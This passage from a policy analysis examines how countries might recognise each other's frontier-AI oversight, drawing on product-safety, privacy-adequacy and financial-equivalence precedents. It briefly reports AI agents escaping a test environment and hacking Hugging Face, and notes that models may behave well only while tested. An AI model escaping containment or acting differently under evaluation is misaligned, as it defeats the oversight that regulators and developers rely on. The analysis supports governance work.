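The practices are less certain to pass the equivalence test. They are probably stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because they cover near misses. But they don't count an event as a control incident if an attacker's instructions are the main cause of the model's behaviour, and California would surely want to hear about a catastrophe that began with a jailbreak. The state would also have to compare the deadlines.

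The White House task force's demand for incident reports, also from October, is broader. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force considers reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. California could supply a penalty, but it would first need a document with definite standards to designate.

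### New York's version and the threat of pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar clause. The wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* is close to California's and includes the duty to revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers using the federal route must send the state copies of what they file, which is an improvement on California's model.

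Even with these two clauses, developers may still have to file more than one report. New York requires most incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a federal rule allowed ten days, California could designate it but New York probably could not, and developers would have to file twice. The clauses also don't let either state designate the other's law, so the two states have not agreed to accept each other's reporting, even though their statutes are closely related.

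Congress could make both clauses irrelevant through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that overrides state law. A House draft from June proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In late November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still found that US reporting requirements rested largely on state law, so California's clause remains available.

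Pre-emption would take away California's right to decide whether the federal rule is good enough. A host country is in a stronger position, because no foreign legislature can override its law.

### Would the same clause work across borders?

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The law as passed lets developers substitute federal compliance for state compliance only for incident reports, and it doesn't accept the EU code as a substitute. OpenAI still welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

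A British version could replace "federal" with "foreign" and borrow New York's requirement to send copies. It would also need to cover incidents that the home country doesn't count.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that OpenAI may not have been required to notify the Office, because the AI Act defines serious incidents narrowly.

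If the EU had accepted compliance with California's reporting rule in place of its own, OpenAI could have complied fully without reporting anything to the EU. A host can avoid this by accepting the home jurisdiction's deadline and format for reports but keeping its own definition of an incident. Developers would save less work, since they would still have to check each event against every host's definition. In return, the host would receive reports of incidents that meet its own definition even if they fall below the home jurisdiction's threshold.

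### Korea, Britain and digital trade agreements

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, contains a limited equivalence rule. A company that provides high-impact AI, roughly the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, can count comparable measures already taken under other laws toward the Act's requirements. The rule seems aimed at overlaps within Korean law, much like the Omnibus clause in Europe. To hold large foreign developers accountable locally, the Act requires them to appoint a representative in Korea.

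Britain has gone further in product law. It accepts the EU's CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, on many goods, although the EU does not accept British certification in return. Under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, ministers can also let products that meet specified EU rules count as meeting British ones. Unilateral decisions of this kind seem to suit most AI host countries. However, the Act covers physical products, so it might help with an AI-equipped machine but would hardly apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

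Digital trade agreements cover online services, but their commitments on AI are weak. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, commits its members to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trustworthy AI. The Singapore–Australia Digital Economy Agreement, signed the same year, goes a little further, because the two governments acknowledge that cross-border recognition of conformity assessment can support the digital economy. Neither agreement obliges a government to accept a particular AI test or audit.

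Some trade agreements may affect AI oversight more through their rules on source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to a company's source code as a condition of selling software in its market. Regulators can still require access for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could therefore probably examine the code behind an American model after a serious incident, but it would have a weaker legal case for demanding the code from every developer before release, and might have to rely on American authorities for such routine checks.

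## How do product-safety recognition agreements work, and what would carry over to AI?

A country that relies on foreign safety checks needs a way to approve the people who do them and to drop those who do them badly. The EU and the United States signed an agreement with such a procedure in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect that December, according to the Official Journal's *Agreement on mutual recognition* (1999). It covered six sectors: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's radio noise disturbs other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. Transatlantic trade in these sectors came to more than €50 billion a year, according to CORDIS's *Standards make Atlantic crossing*.

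Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015) conclude in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the agreement worked for only about a fifth of the export flows at the time. Because the same two governments signed up to every sector on the same day, the sectors that failed are a useful guide to what could go wrong with AI.

### How each side approved the other's assessors

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and an annex for each sector. The telecoms annex, for example, lists the laws and products it covers and the authorities that may designate assessors, and leaves space to list the assessors. As is usual under a mutual recognition agreement, an American laboratory that tests a radio for the European market applies European rules.

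To get on the list, the laboratory applies to an American authority such as NIST, which checks its competence and designates it. The United States then proposes the laboratory to the EU, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it and can take another 30 to verify evidence. To keep the laboratory off the list, the EU has to contest the laboratory's competence with documented evidence.

The telecoms annex began with a 24-month trial. During the trial, regulators had to accept and evaluate reports from the other side's laboratories, but they still issued the approvals themselves, within six weeks of receiving a report. This let them see how good the reports were before they had to depend on them.

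A joint committee runs the agreement. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so the agreement includes a procedure for deadlocks. If the EU contests a listed American laboratory, the laboratory gets a chance to reply. The committee for that sector has ten days to settle the matter, and the joint committee then has another ten. If the two sides still disagree, the EU can have the laboratory suspended until they agree on its future. Either side can use this procedure to have a laboratory suspended within about three weeks, but neither can remove one from the list alone.

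Suppose Britain and the United States signed an agreement like this for AI audits. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with version 5.2 after 69 days, so a three-week procedure would let Britain stop relying on a careless American auditor while the model it audited was still in use.

The rule for old certificates would suit AI less well. When a laboratory is suspended, each side keeps accepting its earlier results unless a regulator decides otherwise, for instance on safety grounds. That makes sense for radios, since most of the laboratory's past tests were probably sound. But an AI auditor may have issued only a few certificates, each for a model with millions of users. Under an AI agreement, earlier certificates should probably lapse unless the host confirms them.

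In an emergency, regulators can also pull a dangerous product from their market whatever its certificate says, as long as they tell the other side within 15 days and give reasons. Britain could block Fable this way, although the power would be of little use against a model whose weights anyone can download. Neither side has to accept certificates from the other's partner countries. If Britain accepted audits from a country with lax auditors, the United States would not have to accept them too.

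TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer groups, warns that such agreements make the two sides' procedures harder to improve by tying them together. The agreement's terms partly address this, because each side keeps the right to set its own level of protection and normally only has to give 60 days' notice of a change. But if one side adds a new test without recognising the other side's assessors for it, and the other side's exporters lose access, the other side can suspend its own obligations in that sector. The threat of suspension would matter little to a host with no frontier developer, but it would matter more between the United States and the EU.

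### Why telecoms worked and electrical safety did not

*Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, an OECD study by Correia de Brito and colleagues, reports that all the EU's telecoms agreements seem to work satisfactorily, while those on medical devices and electrical safety have not been very successful. The evidence is thin because many countries keep no register of the certificates issued under their agreements. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by keeping a public list of certificates from the start.

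Telecoms was an easy sector for mutual recognition. Equipment from different countries has to work on the same networks, so companies and governments had already agreed on many international standards. To test electromagnetic compatibility, a laboratory measures how much radio noise a device gives off and compares the figure with a limit. The electromagnetic compatibility annex is still in use, and under it NIST nominates American laboratories to the European Commission as notified bodies and monitors them afterwards.

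Electrical safety is at least as easy to measure, since laboratories in Munich and Ohio can test equally well whether a plug overheats. The annex stalled because the two sides disagreed about who should check products and when. American employers must use electrical equipment that an independent laboratory has certified before sale, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, decides which laboratories qualify. EHS Today's *OSHA Will Not Adopt EU's SDoC System* explains that EU manufacturers declare their own products safe, and governments check products already on the market.

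Under the electrical safety annex, a European laboratory still needed a full assessment under OSHA's own procedures and then OSHA's consent, which the agency would normally give or refuse within 120 business days. European authorities carried out the site visits, but OSHA made the decision. In telecoms, by contrast, the United States needed evidence to keep a European laboratory out. American laboratories gained little from the annex in return, because EU law didn't require a laboratory's certificate and their reports mattered only if a European authority challenged a product.

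The European Commission later tried a different approach, asking the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations. According to OSHA's notice on the proposal, the Commission considered the American system a trade barrier. OSHA refused the request in December 2010. The divide has lasted, and it extends beyond plugs. Orgalim's *Position Paper EU US MRA* (2023) counts about 160 EU notified bodies for machinery, of which OSHA also recognises three as testing laboratories. Orgalim represents European manufacturers and wants a new agreement, but the number is so low that any bias hardly matters.

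An electrical safety dispute could also delay telecoms, because the negotiators had tied the sectors together. The telecoms and electromagnetic annexes were to leave their trial period only once a "representative number" of assessors had gained acceptance under the electrical safety annex. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito explain that the EU had tried to balance the deal by adding three sectors in which it was relatively competitive, and that the problems accumulated in those sectors. An AI agreement should avoid such links. If Britain and the United States could agree on audits of data-centre security, they should be able to recognise each other's audits before they agree on tests for biological weapons.

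### Reluctant regulators and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to apply the medical-devices annex, had doubts about it. According to the trade magazine MD+DI, negotiators were under pressure from a signing ceremony planned for President Clinton's visit to Europe, so they changed the wording to leave more room for interpretation. They still missed the date, and the change worried the FDA's enforcement staff.

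Under its 1998 rule, the FDA "may normally endorse" certain reports from European assessors, but only if it had found the assessor's procedures equivalent. The FDA chose the assessors and could still reject a report, so TACD overstated the loss of control when it objected that the annex handed public duties to private bodies abroad. But these safeguards also made the annex less useful, because a manufacturer that paid a European assessor might still face an American review.

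Pelkmans and Correia de Brito conclude that domestic regulators must be satisfied, during and after the negotiations, that an agreement won't weaken their safety aims. They add that regulators of medicines and medical devices later found cheaper ways to cooperate without a treaty. One is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which an approved organisation audits a manufacturer's quality system once and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow the product.

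A shared audit looks more promising for AI than the 1998 annex. Several hosts could agree on what an audit of a developer must cover, jointly approve a few auditors, and share one report on Anthropic. A host with a cautious regulator could join without promising to accept the report's conclusion.

### Medicines: one inspectorate at a time

The medicines annex covered government inspections of factories. In 1998 it set a three-year transition period, in which the FDA and the European inspectorates were to exchange reports, train together and carry out joint inspections. To count as equivalent, an inspectorate needed adequate rules and "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance". The importing side would then normally endorse its reports. If a report contradicted itself, or defects turned up in the medicines, the importing side could ask for an explanation, then request a new inspection,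 and finally send its own inspectors.

The transition period ended without a working system, and the annex went unused for more than a decade. Cooperation resumed in 2014, when FDA staff began observing European inspectorates' audits of one another. The two sides agreed on an amended annex in 2017, and the FDA assessed the national inspectorates in turn. It examined, among other things, their legal powers, conflict-of-interest rules, staff training and samples of past inspection reports.

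Recognition started in November 2017 with eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The FDA added others as it finished assessing them, and accepted Slovakia, the last of the 28 member states, in July 2019. Germany was accepted a few weeks before Slovakia, despite its large pharmaceutical industry. The EU's job was simpler because it had only one American agency to assess.

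The 1998 text already allowed the two sides to list individual inspectorates, so the legal idea wasn't new. The European audits gave the FDA evidence it would otherwise have had to collect itself, and the FDA could begin with the countries that were ready. By then, both sides were also keen to free inspectors for factories in countries such as China and India.

A host could treat AI regulators in the same way. Japan, for example, could assess CAISI first and the British institute a year later, without waiting for a general agreement among all the countries with such institutes. It could also accept only some of an institute's work, such as CAISI's cyber tests but not its biological ones, just as the original medicines annex allowed limits by type of inspection or product. The FDA was also to accept reports from an inspectorate that had not yet proved itself if it inspected jointly with one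 that had, provided the unproven inspectorate's government could enforce the findings. A new AI institute could similarly build a record by working with an established one.

An AI institute's past work would be difficult to assess. Medicines inspectors visit many factories and apply the same written rules, so an outsider can compare their reports and judge whether the work is consistent. An AI institute tests a small number of models and changes its methods as the models improve. An assessor could check the institute's independence, staff and powers, but would have few comparable reports to review.

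### Common Criteria, the closest precedent

Software is closer to AI than electrical goods or medicines are, and governments have recognised each other's software security certificates since the late 1990s. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept that certificate.

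A country can join Common Criteria without its own certification body, because some members only accept certificates that others issue. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as "certificate consuming" participants in the summer of 2025, bringing the total to 36. Most countries that host AI would also lack a certification body, and membership would at least give them a say in how the issuing countries work.

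Certificates can carry one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level shows how closely the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At the lower levels, the laboratory works mainly from tests and descriptions of the design. At EAL4 it also examines source code, and the highest level requires formal, mathematical methods. The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits follow a similar idea.

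Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. That year's revised arrangement lowered the general limit to EAL2. Members now recognise a certificate above that limit only if the laboratory followed a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests written by experts from several countries for one type of product. If a German certificate includes deeper checks, other members recognise them only up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

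After more than a decade of cooperation, these governments chose to recognise less. Deeper evaluations take longer and cost more. They also rely more on the evaluator's judgment, and it is hard to show that a laboratory in another country would have reached the same result. With a shared profile, laboratories run the same tests and their results are easier to compare.

A broad AI arrangement modelled on Common Criteria might recognise only the shallower audits, although a host would most like to rely on the deepest. A smaller group of countries could agree to recognise deeper ones. Under a separate agreement, SOG-IS, several European countries recognised each other's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience.

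Profiles also address the problem of vendors choosing which security claims to have certified, which AI developers could easily reproduce. A Common Criteria certificate confirms that a product meets a stated set of security claims. If the vendor writes those claims alone, it can leave out the attacks that worry customers most, making the certificate accurate but not very useful. Anthropic's figure for the Fable classifier was similarly limited because it covered one reported jailbreak. A shared profile for protecting model weights could specify in advance which attackers, systems and staff an auditor must consider.

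Members check each other as well. Before a country may issue certificates that others accept, experts from existing members follow its certification body through real evaluations. They then reassess each body at least every five years. That may be enough for a body that certifies firewalls by a stable method, but most of today's AI tests did not exist five years ago, so a yearly review seems more sensible for AI auditors.

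According to SOG-IS's *Certificate validity*, certification bodies also used to issue certificates with no expiry date, even though an unchanged product can become unsafe as attackers learn new techniques. Since 2019 the normal limit has been five years, but Fable would need a much shorter one.

Finally, a member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law, particularly when the product will protect classified information. This exception matters little for ordinary software, because a bank can rely on a foreign certificate for its firewall even if the defence ministry in the same country orders its own evaluation.

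For frontier AI, the exception could cover most of the important tests. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks may involve classified knowledge, so a home government could refuse to share them and a host could refuse to rely on them. Tying the exception to the user, as Common Criteria does, would help. Governments would run their own checks on models for classified work and accept foreign certificates for the public version. Even then, a home government might withhold the details of its most sensitive tests, and the host would have to decide how far to trust a certificate without them.

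### How ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cross borders

One kind of AI certificate is already accepted internationally without any agreement between governments. It covers how an organisation manages AI, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the American body ANAB.

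A customer in Madrid has probably never heard of Schellman but can rely on the accreditation system behind the firm. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable. For many years they did this through two networks, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. The two decided in 2019 to merge, and their successor had admitted 156 accreditation bodies by the end of 2025, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. The successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), announced at its launch on 1 January that it runs its own single recognition arrangement.

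UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The OECD study notes that such arrangements are voluntary and create no obligations for governments, so for them the principle is more an aim than a fact. A Spanish regulator can ignore Anthropic's certificate even if a company in Madrid accepts it as proof of good management.

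The networks are still useful to regulators because mutual review makes it harder for a government to favour weak domestic assessors, at least where the reviewers have a clear standard to apply. In the EU, for example, the criteria for designating notified bodies were once vague, and the OECD study reports that member states sometimes designated bodies that lacked the competence or experience as a domestic "favour". Reforms from 2008 introduced clearer criteria, a single accreditation body in each country and peer review among the accreditation bodies. The number of notified bodies then fell considerably.

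*Aiming for AI Interoperability* finds that companies don't know which firms to hire to check their compliance with the many AI rules and standards. Accreditation can help them choose, but its value depends on what the standard requires.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a management process. A developer must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct problems. The certifier checks whether the process exists and whether staff follow it. It returns for surveillance visits each year and renews the certificate every three years.

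If a developer's process calls for a biological-weapons test before each release, the certifier may ask to see the results and the name of the manager who approved the release. It does not repeat the test, and the standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give with such weapons. A developer could run a weak test, record it carefully, release a dangerous model and keep its certificate. Similarly, a regulator could not have learned from Anthropic's certificate whether Fable would withstand the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026.

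The certificate still has some value to a host, because a developer that records which version it tested, who approved it and what changed afterwards is easier to audit. A host could reasonably ask for a certificate before it reads the safety evidence, but the certificate would be a poor substitute for that evidence.

### Which AI checks are ready?

Telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility had written tests, competent assessors who could be expected to reach much the same result, and regulators willing to use that result. The table sorts AI checks mainly by whether they have a written test and whether competent assessors could be expected to agree.

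| AI check | What the assessor examines | Ready for recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Whether required records exist, are complete and match the version in use | Yes |
| Security controls | Who can reach the model weights, and whether the protections hold up in tests | Yes, once governments agree on a profile |
| Resistance to known jailbreaks | Whether a named version withstands a fixed set of attacks | Partly, for a short time |
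| Dangerous capabilities | How much the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack | No, useful only as evidence |
| Misalignment | Whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend | No |

Documentation is the easiest place to start. An American auditor can confirm that Anthropic's records are complete and that the model on sale is the one it tested, and a British auditor with the same access should reach the same answer. The auditor would vouch only for the records, not for the judgments in them. Even this limited check would be useful, because a regulator can do little with a test result without knowing which version of the model was tested.

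**Security controls** need more work. Auditors already check access rights, encryption and logs in other industries, but there is no profile for frontier models that specifies, for instance, whether the weights must be protected only from criminals or also from foreign intelligence services. A certificate that covers only criminals would be of little use to a host worried about intelligence services. Recognition would be especially valuable for these controls, because a host can hardly inspect them itself.

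**Jailbreak tests** fall in between. Governments could agree on a fixed set of attacks, and two laboratories that ran them on the same version of a model would get similar results. However, developers could train a model to resist exactly those attacks, so the host would need to keep some of them secret. New attacks also appear all the time, so a certificate might be good for only a few weeks.

A test can show that a model has a **dangerous capability**, but if the model fails, it may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The result depends on their skill, their time and the tools they give the model. Two regulators could also interpret the same results differently, as with Anthropic's judgment about novel weapons.

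**Misalignment** is harder still, because a model may behave well only while it is being tested. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mainly Chinese and some British experts, counts deception and loss of control among the catastrophic risks and finds that the conditions that could trigger them are not well enough understood. Governments can't set a pass mark for misalignment until researchers know how to measure it.

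The same report assesses 24 countries and finds that most are weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Many home regulators would therefore struggle to supply good evidence on these risks, even if a host wanted to rely on it.

A host can still recognise part of the work on dangerous capabilities. It could accept a foreign body's finding that the testers were competent and independent, had the access they needed, tested the right version and reported everything they found. It would then draw its own conclusion from the results. Joint tests by AI safety institutes could later show which methods give the same results when different teams use them, and governments could write profiles for those methods first.

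## How do data-adequacy and financial equivalence decisions work, and what would carry over to AI?

An equivalence decision requires more trust than most product-safety agreements, because the host accepts foreign rules as well as foreign checks. The EU has made these decisions for personal data since 2000, and European and American financial regulators make them for clearing houses, stock exchanges and banks. Judges struck down two of the best-known decisions and the EU let another lapse, for reasons that matter for designing an AI version.

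### How the EU decides that a country is adequate

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts exports of personal data because a company could otherwise escape the law by moving its data abroad. An adequacy decision lifts the restrictions for a country, territory, sector or international organisation. Companies can then send data there without a special contract, a regulator's permission or a separate risk assessment (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining data adequacy*).

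The European Commission assesses the foreign system under Article 45 of the GDPR, which covers transfers of personal data to other countries and international organisations. It must examine the country's laws and how they work in practice, including the government's access to data and people's ability to go to court. It must also consider the country's international commitments and whether an independent authority exists, functions effectively and can enforce the rules.

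The Commission then publishes a draft and asks the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, for a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft, and if they approve it, the Commission adopts the decision. The European Parliament has no vote. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, it can ask the Commission to amend or withdraw a decision, but only on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers.

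The formal steps can be quick. The Commission asked for the EDPB's opinion on Brazil on 5 September 2025, received a 145-page response two months later and adopted the adequacy decision on 26 January 2026. The talks beforehand may take years. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports that talks with Kenya began in 2024 and ended only in November 2026, and that neither side had yet adopted a formal decision.

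After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If it finds that protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and can do so immediately in urgent cases. It must also consult the other government about fixing the problem.

By September 2026 the list covered 16 countries and territories and one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. Some of the decisions are partial. Canada's covers only commercial organisations subject to its private-sector privacy law, and the American decision covers only companies that have joined a particular scheme.

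Britain has two adequacy decisions, one for general use and one for law enforcement. The originals, from 2021, were due to expire in June 2025, but the Commission extended them by six months while Britain finished changing its data law. The Commission renewed both on 19 December 2025, and they now expire on 27 December 2031 unless it renews them again. Most other countries' adequacy decisions, by contrast, stay in force until someone acts to end them.

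An expiry date would also make sense for AI, although six years is far too long. An equivalence decision covers a country's oversight rather than a single model, so it need not lapse each time Anthropic releases a new version of Fable. But the laws and testing methods behind that oversight are new and still changing, so one or two years seems more sensible.

### What the Court found wanting in American law

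Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, had used Facebook since 2008, and Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent his data to the United States. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, Schrems complained to the Irish data protection commissioner. The commissioner rejected the complaint because he saw no evidence that American intelligence had looked at Schrems's data, and because the European Commission had already found American data protection adequate in 2000 under Safe Harbour, a scheme companies could join by promising to follow a list of privacy principles.

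The case reached the EU's highest court, which declared the Safe Harbour decision invalid on 6 October 2015. The judgment, now known as Schrems I, set the standard for every later adequacy decision. Foreign law need not be identical to EU law, but it must ensure "essentially equivalent" protection, and its safeguards must work in practice.

The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), gives the Court's reasons. The Commission had examined only the scheme and made no finding about American law as a whole. The scheme bound the companies that joined it but not the US government. Where national security required it, those companies had to disregard the scheme's privacy principles without limit. The government could gain general access to the content of messages, and Europeans had no legal means to see, correct or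 delete the data it held on them.

A host could repeat the first of these mistakes with AI. If Britain accepted American oversight after reading only Anthropic's safety framework and the audit rules, it would miss any power the US government has to override them, for example by ordering a developer to withhold a test report from foreigners. The reported request to keep unreleased models from AISI makes this a realistic worry.

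In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national privacy regulator must be able to examine a complaint about data transfers to another country "with complete independence", even when the Commission has already declared that country adequate. The regulator can't strike down the Commission's decision, but it can take its doubts to a national court, which can refer them to the Court of Justice. A host country should keep a similar power for AI, so that its own institute can still investigate a model after ministers have accepted another country's oversight.

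The Commission tried again in July 2016 with Privacy Shield, which added an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Schrems challenged transfers again, and the Court struck down Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020 in Schrems II, formally *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd*.

This time the judges examined particular American powers, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The Court found that Section 702 set no limits on that power and gave foreigners no guarantees, so the surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary. The Ombudsperson did not solve the problem. Computer Weekly's *Schrems mass surveillance complaint knocked back another year or two* reports that the arrangement did not ensure the Ombudsperson's independence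 or provide for decisions binding on the intelligence services.

For AI, a host country should check whether the home country's law protects foreigners less than its own residents, and whether its complaints office has authority over the agencies it is meant to correct.

### The third American decision

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2022 that limited electronic surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Despite its name, the court is a body within the Justice Department. The Commission accepted the new arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. American companies certify each year that they follow its principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against those that break their promises. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026, according to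 *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the framework. His case concerns the independence of the review court and bulk collection of data without prior authorisation. He also sits on the board of France's privacy regulator, but Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that he sued in a personal capacity. He lost on 3 September 2025 and appealed on 31 October, as recorded in EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026.

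The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023, which have since changed. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* describes how the White House had already moved against Democratic members of a surveillance oversight board. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that a president can remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason.

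The Commission's 2023 decision had relied on the opposite rule, that the president can remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The EDPB's chair pointed this out in a letter of 31 July, asked the Commission to assess the consequences, and stressed that independent supervision is a key element of adequacy (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). The privacy group noyb, founded by Schrems, counted 259 references to the FTC in the 2023 decision and called for an orderly withdrawal (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*).

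Officials on both sides defend the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that few complaints ever reached that stage. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government surveillance. IAPP's opinion article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* rejects the claim that the review court does not survive the loss of the FTC's independence.

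The officials may be right that little has changed in day-to-day enforcement. But Article 45 requires the Commission to consider independence as well as powers, and a central factual statement in its decision is no longer true. In *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Max Noll suggests that the president could fix this with an executive order restoring the FTC's independence in European privacy cases, although he thinks the necessary good faith is currently lacking.

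Nearly five months after the ruling, the Commission described its assessment as ongoing. Anthropic released two new versions of Fable in that time. An AI host would need to decide much faster whether it could still rely on a foreign regulator that had lost its independence.

### How financial regulators rely on each other

Clearing houses may be a closer parallel to frontier AI than privacy is. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and collects collateral, called margin, so that one firm's default doesn't spread to others. Clearing houses rarely fail, but the collapse of a large one could damage markets in many countries at once.

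EU law separates the judgment about a country from the judgment about a firm. The European Commission first decides whether a country's rules for clearing houses are equivalent to the EU's. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then decides whether to recognise each clearing house that applies. ESMA also needs a cooperation arrangement that requires the home regulator to give it access to information and tell it promptly if a clearing house breaks its conditions.

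The EU and the United States argued for about three years over how much margin clearing houses should collect. They settled in February 2016, and the next month the European Commission adopted an equivalence decision for clearing houses supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). To benefit, an American clearing house had to apply certain margin rules specified by the European Commission, but the United States didn't have to rewrite its whole rulebook.

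Britain's departure from the EU left a large share of euro contracts being cleared outside the bloc, in London. Under rules in force since 2020, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, sorts foreign clearing houses by their importance to European financial stability. It leaves the less important ones mainly to their home regulators. The more important ones, which include LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe in London, have to meet EU requirements under ESMA's direct supervision, although they can ask ESMA to accept compliance with comparable home rules. The Commission can refuse recognition altogether for services that would be too dangerous even under this supervision.

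In December 2021 ESMA concluded that some services of the two London clearing houses were of substantial systemic importance to the EU. It still advised against ending their recognition, because the costs would exceed the benefits. The Commission has since extended British equivalence twice, most recently until 30 June 2028.

An AI host could sort models the same way, leaving weaker ones to the home regulator and examining the few most capable ones itself. Its scarce evaluators would then work where a mistake would do the most harm. The London case also shows the risk of dependence. Once hospitals and banks rely on Fable, a host may find the oversight behind it inadequate and still decide that ending that reliance would be too disruptive.

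American regulators use substituted compliance for swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments linked to something such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over large swap dealers, including foreign banks that deal with Americans.

In December 2013 the CFTC compared its rules with those of Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It assessed categories such as risk management and record-keeping separately, and accepted some foreign rules but not others. For the EU and Japan, it also accepted certain rules on individual transactions.

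The SEC first approved substituted compliance for Germany, in December 2020, and added France, Britain, Spain and Switzerland in 2021. Its rule requires it to consider the scope and objectives of the foreign requirements, and how effectively the home authority supervises firms and uses its enforcement powers. The SEC must also have an agreement with that authority on supervision and enforcement. It never accepts foreign rules in place of its ban on fraud. A bank that breaks the home rule it relies on loses the benefit of substituted compliance and can be in breach of the American rule. California's clause for AI incident reports works in much the same way.

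### Do politicians decide these cases?

Critics say governments grant and withdraw equivalence for political reasons, and Switzerland is their best evidence. From January 2018, EU investment firms had to trade many shares inside the EU or in a country whose exchanges the Commission had found equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission approved exchanges in the United States, Australia and Hong Kong with no expiry date. It approved the Swiss exchanges for only one year and tied any extension to progress on a broad treaty governing Switzerland's relations with the EU.

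The treaty talks stalled. The Commission extended the decision once, by six months, then let it lapse on 30 June 2019 without arguing that Swiss supervision of exchanges had worsened. Britain, by then outside the EU, recognised the same exchanges in February 2021.

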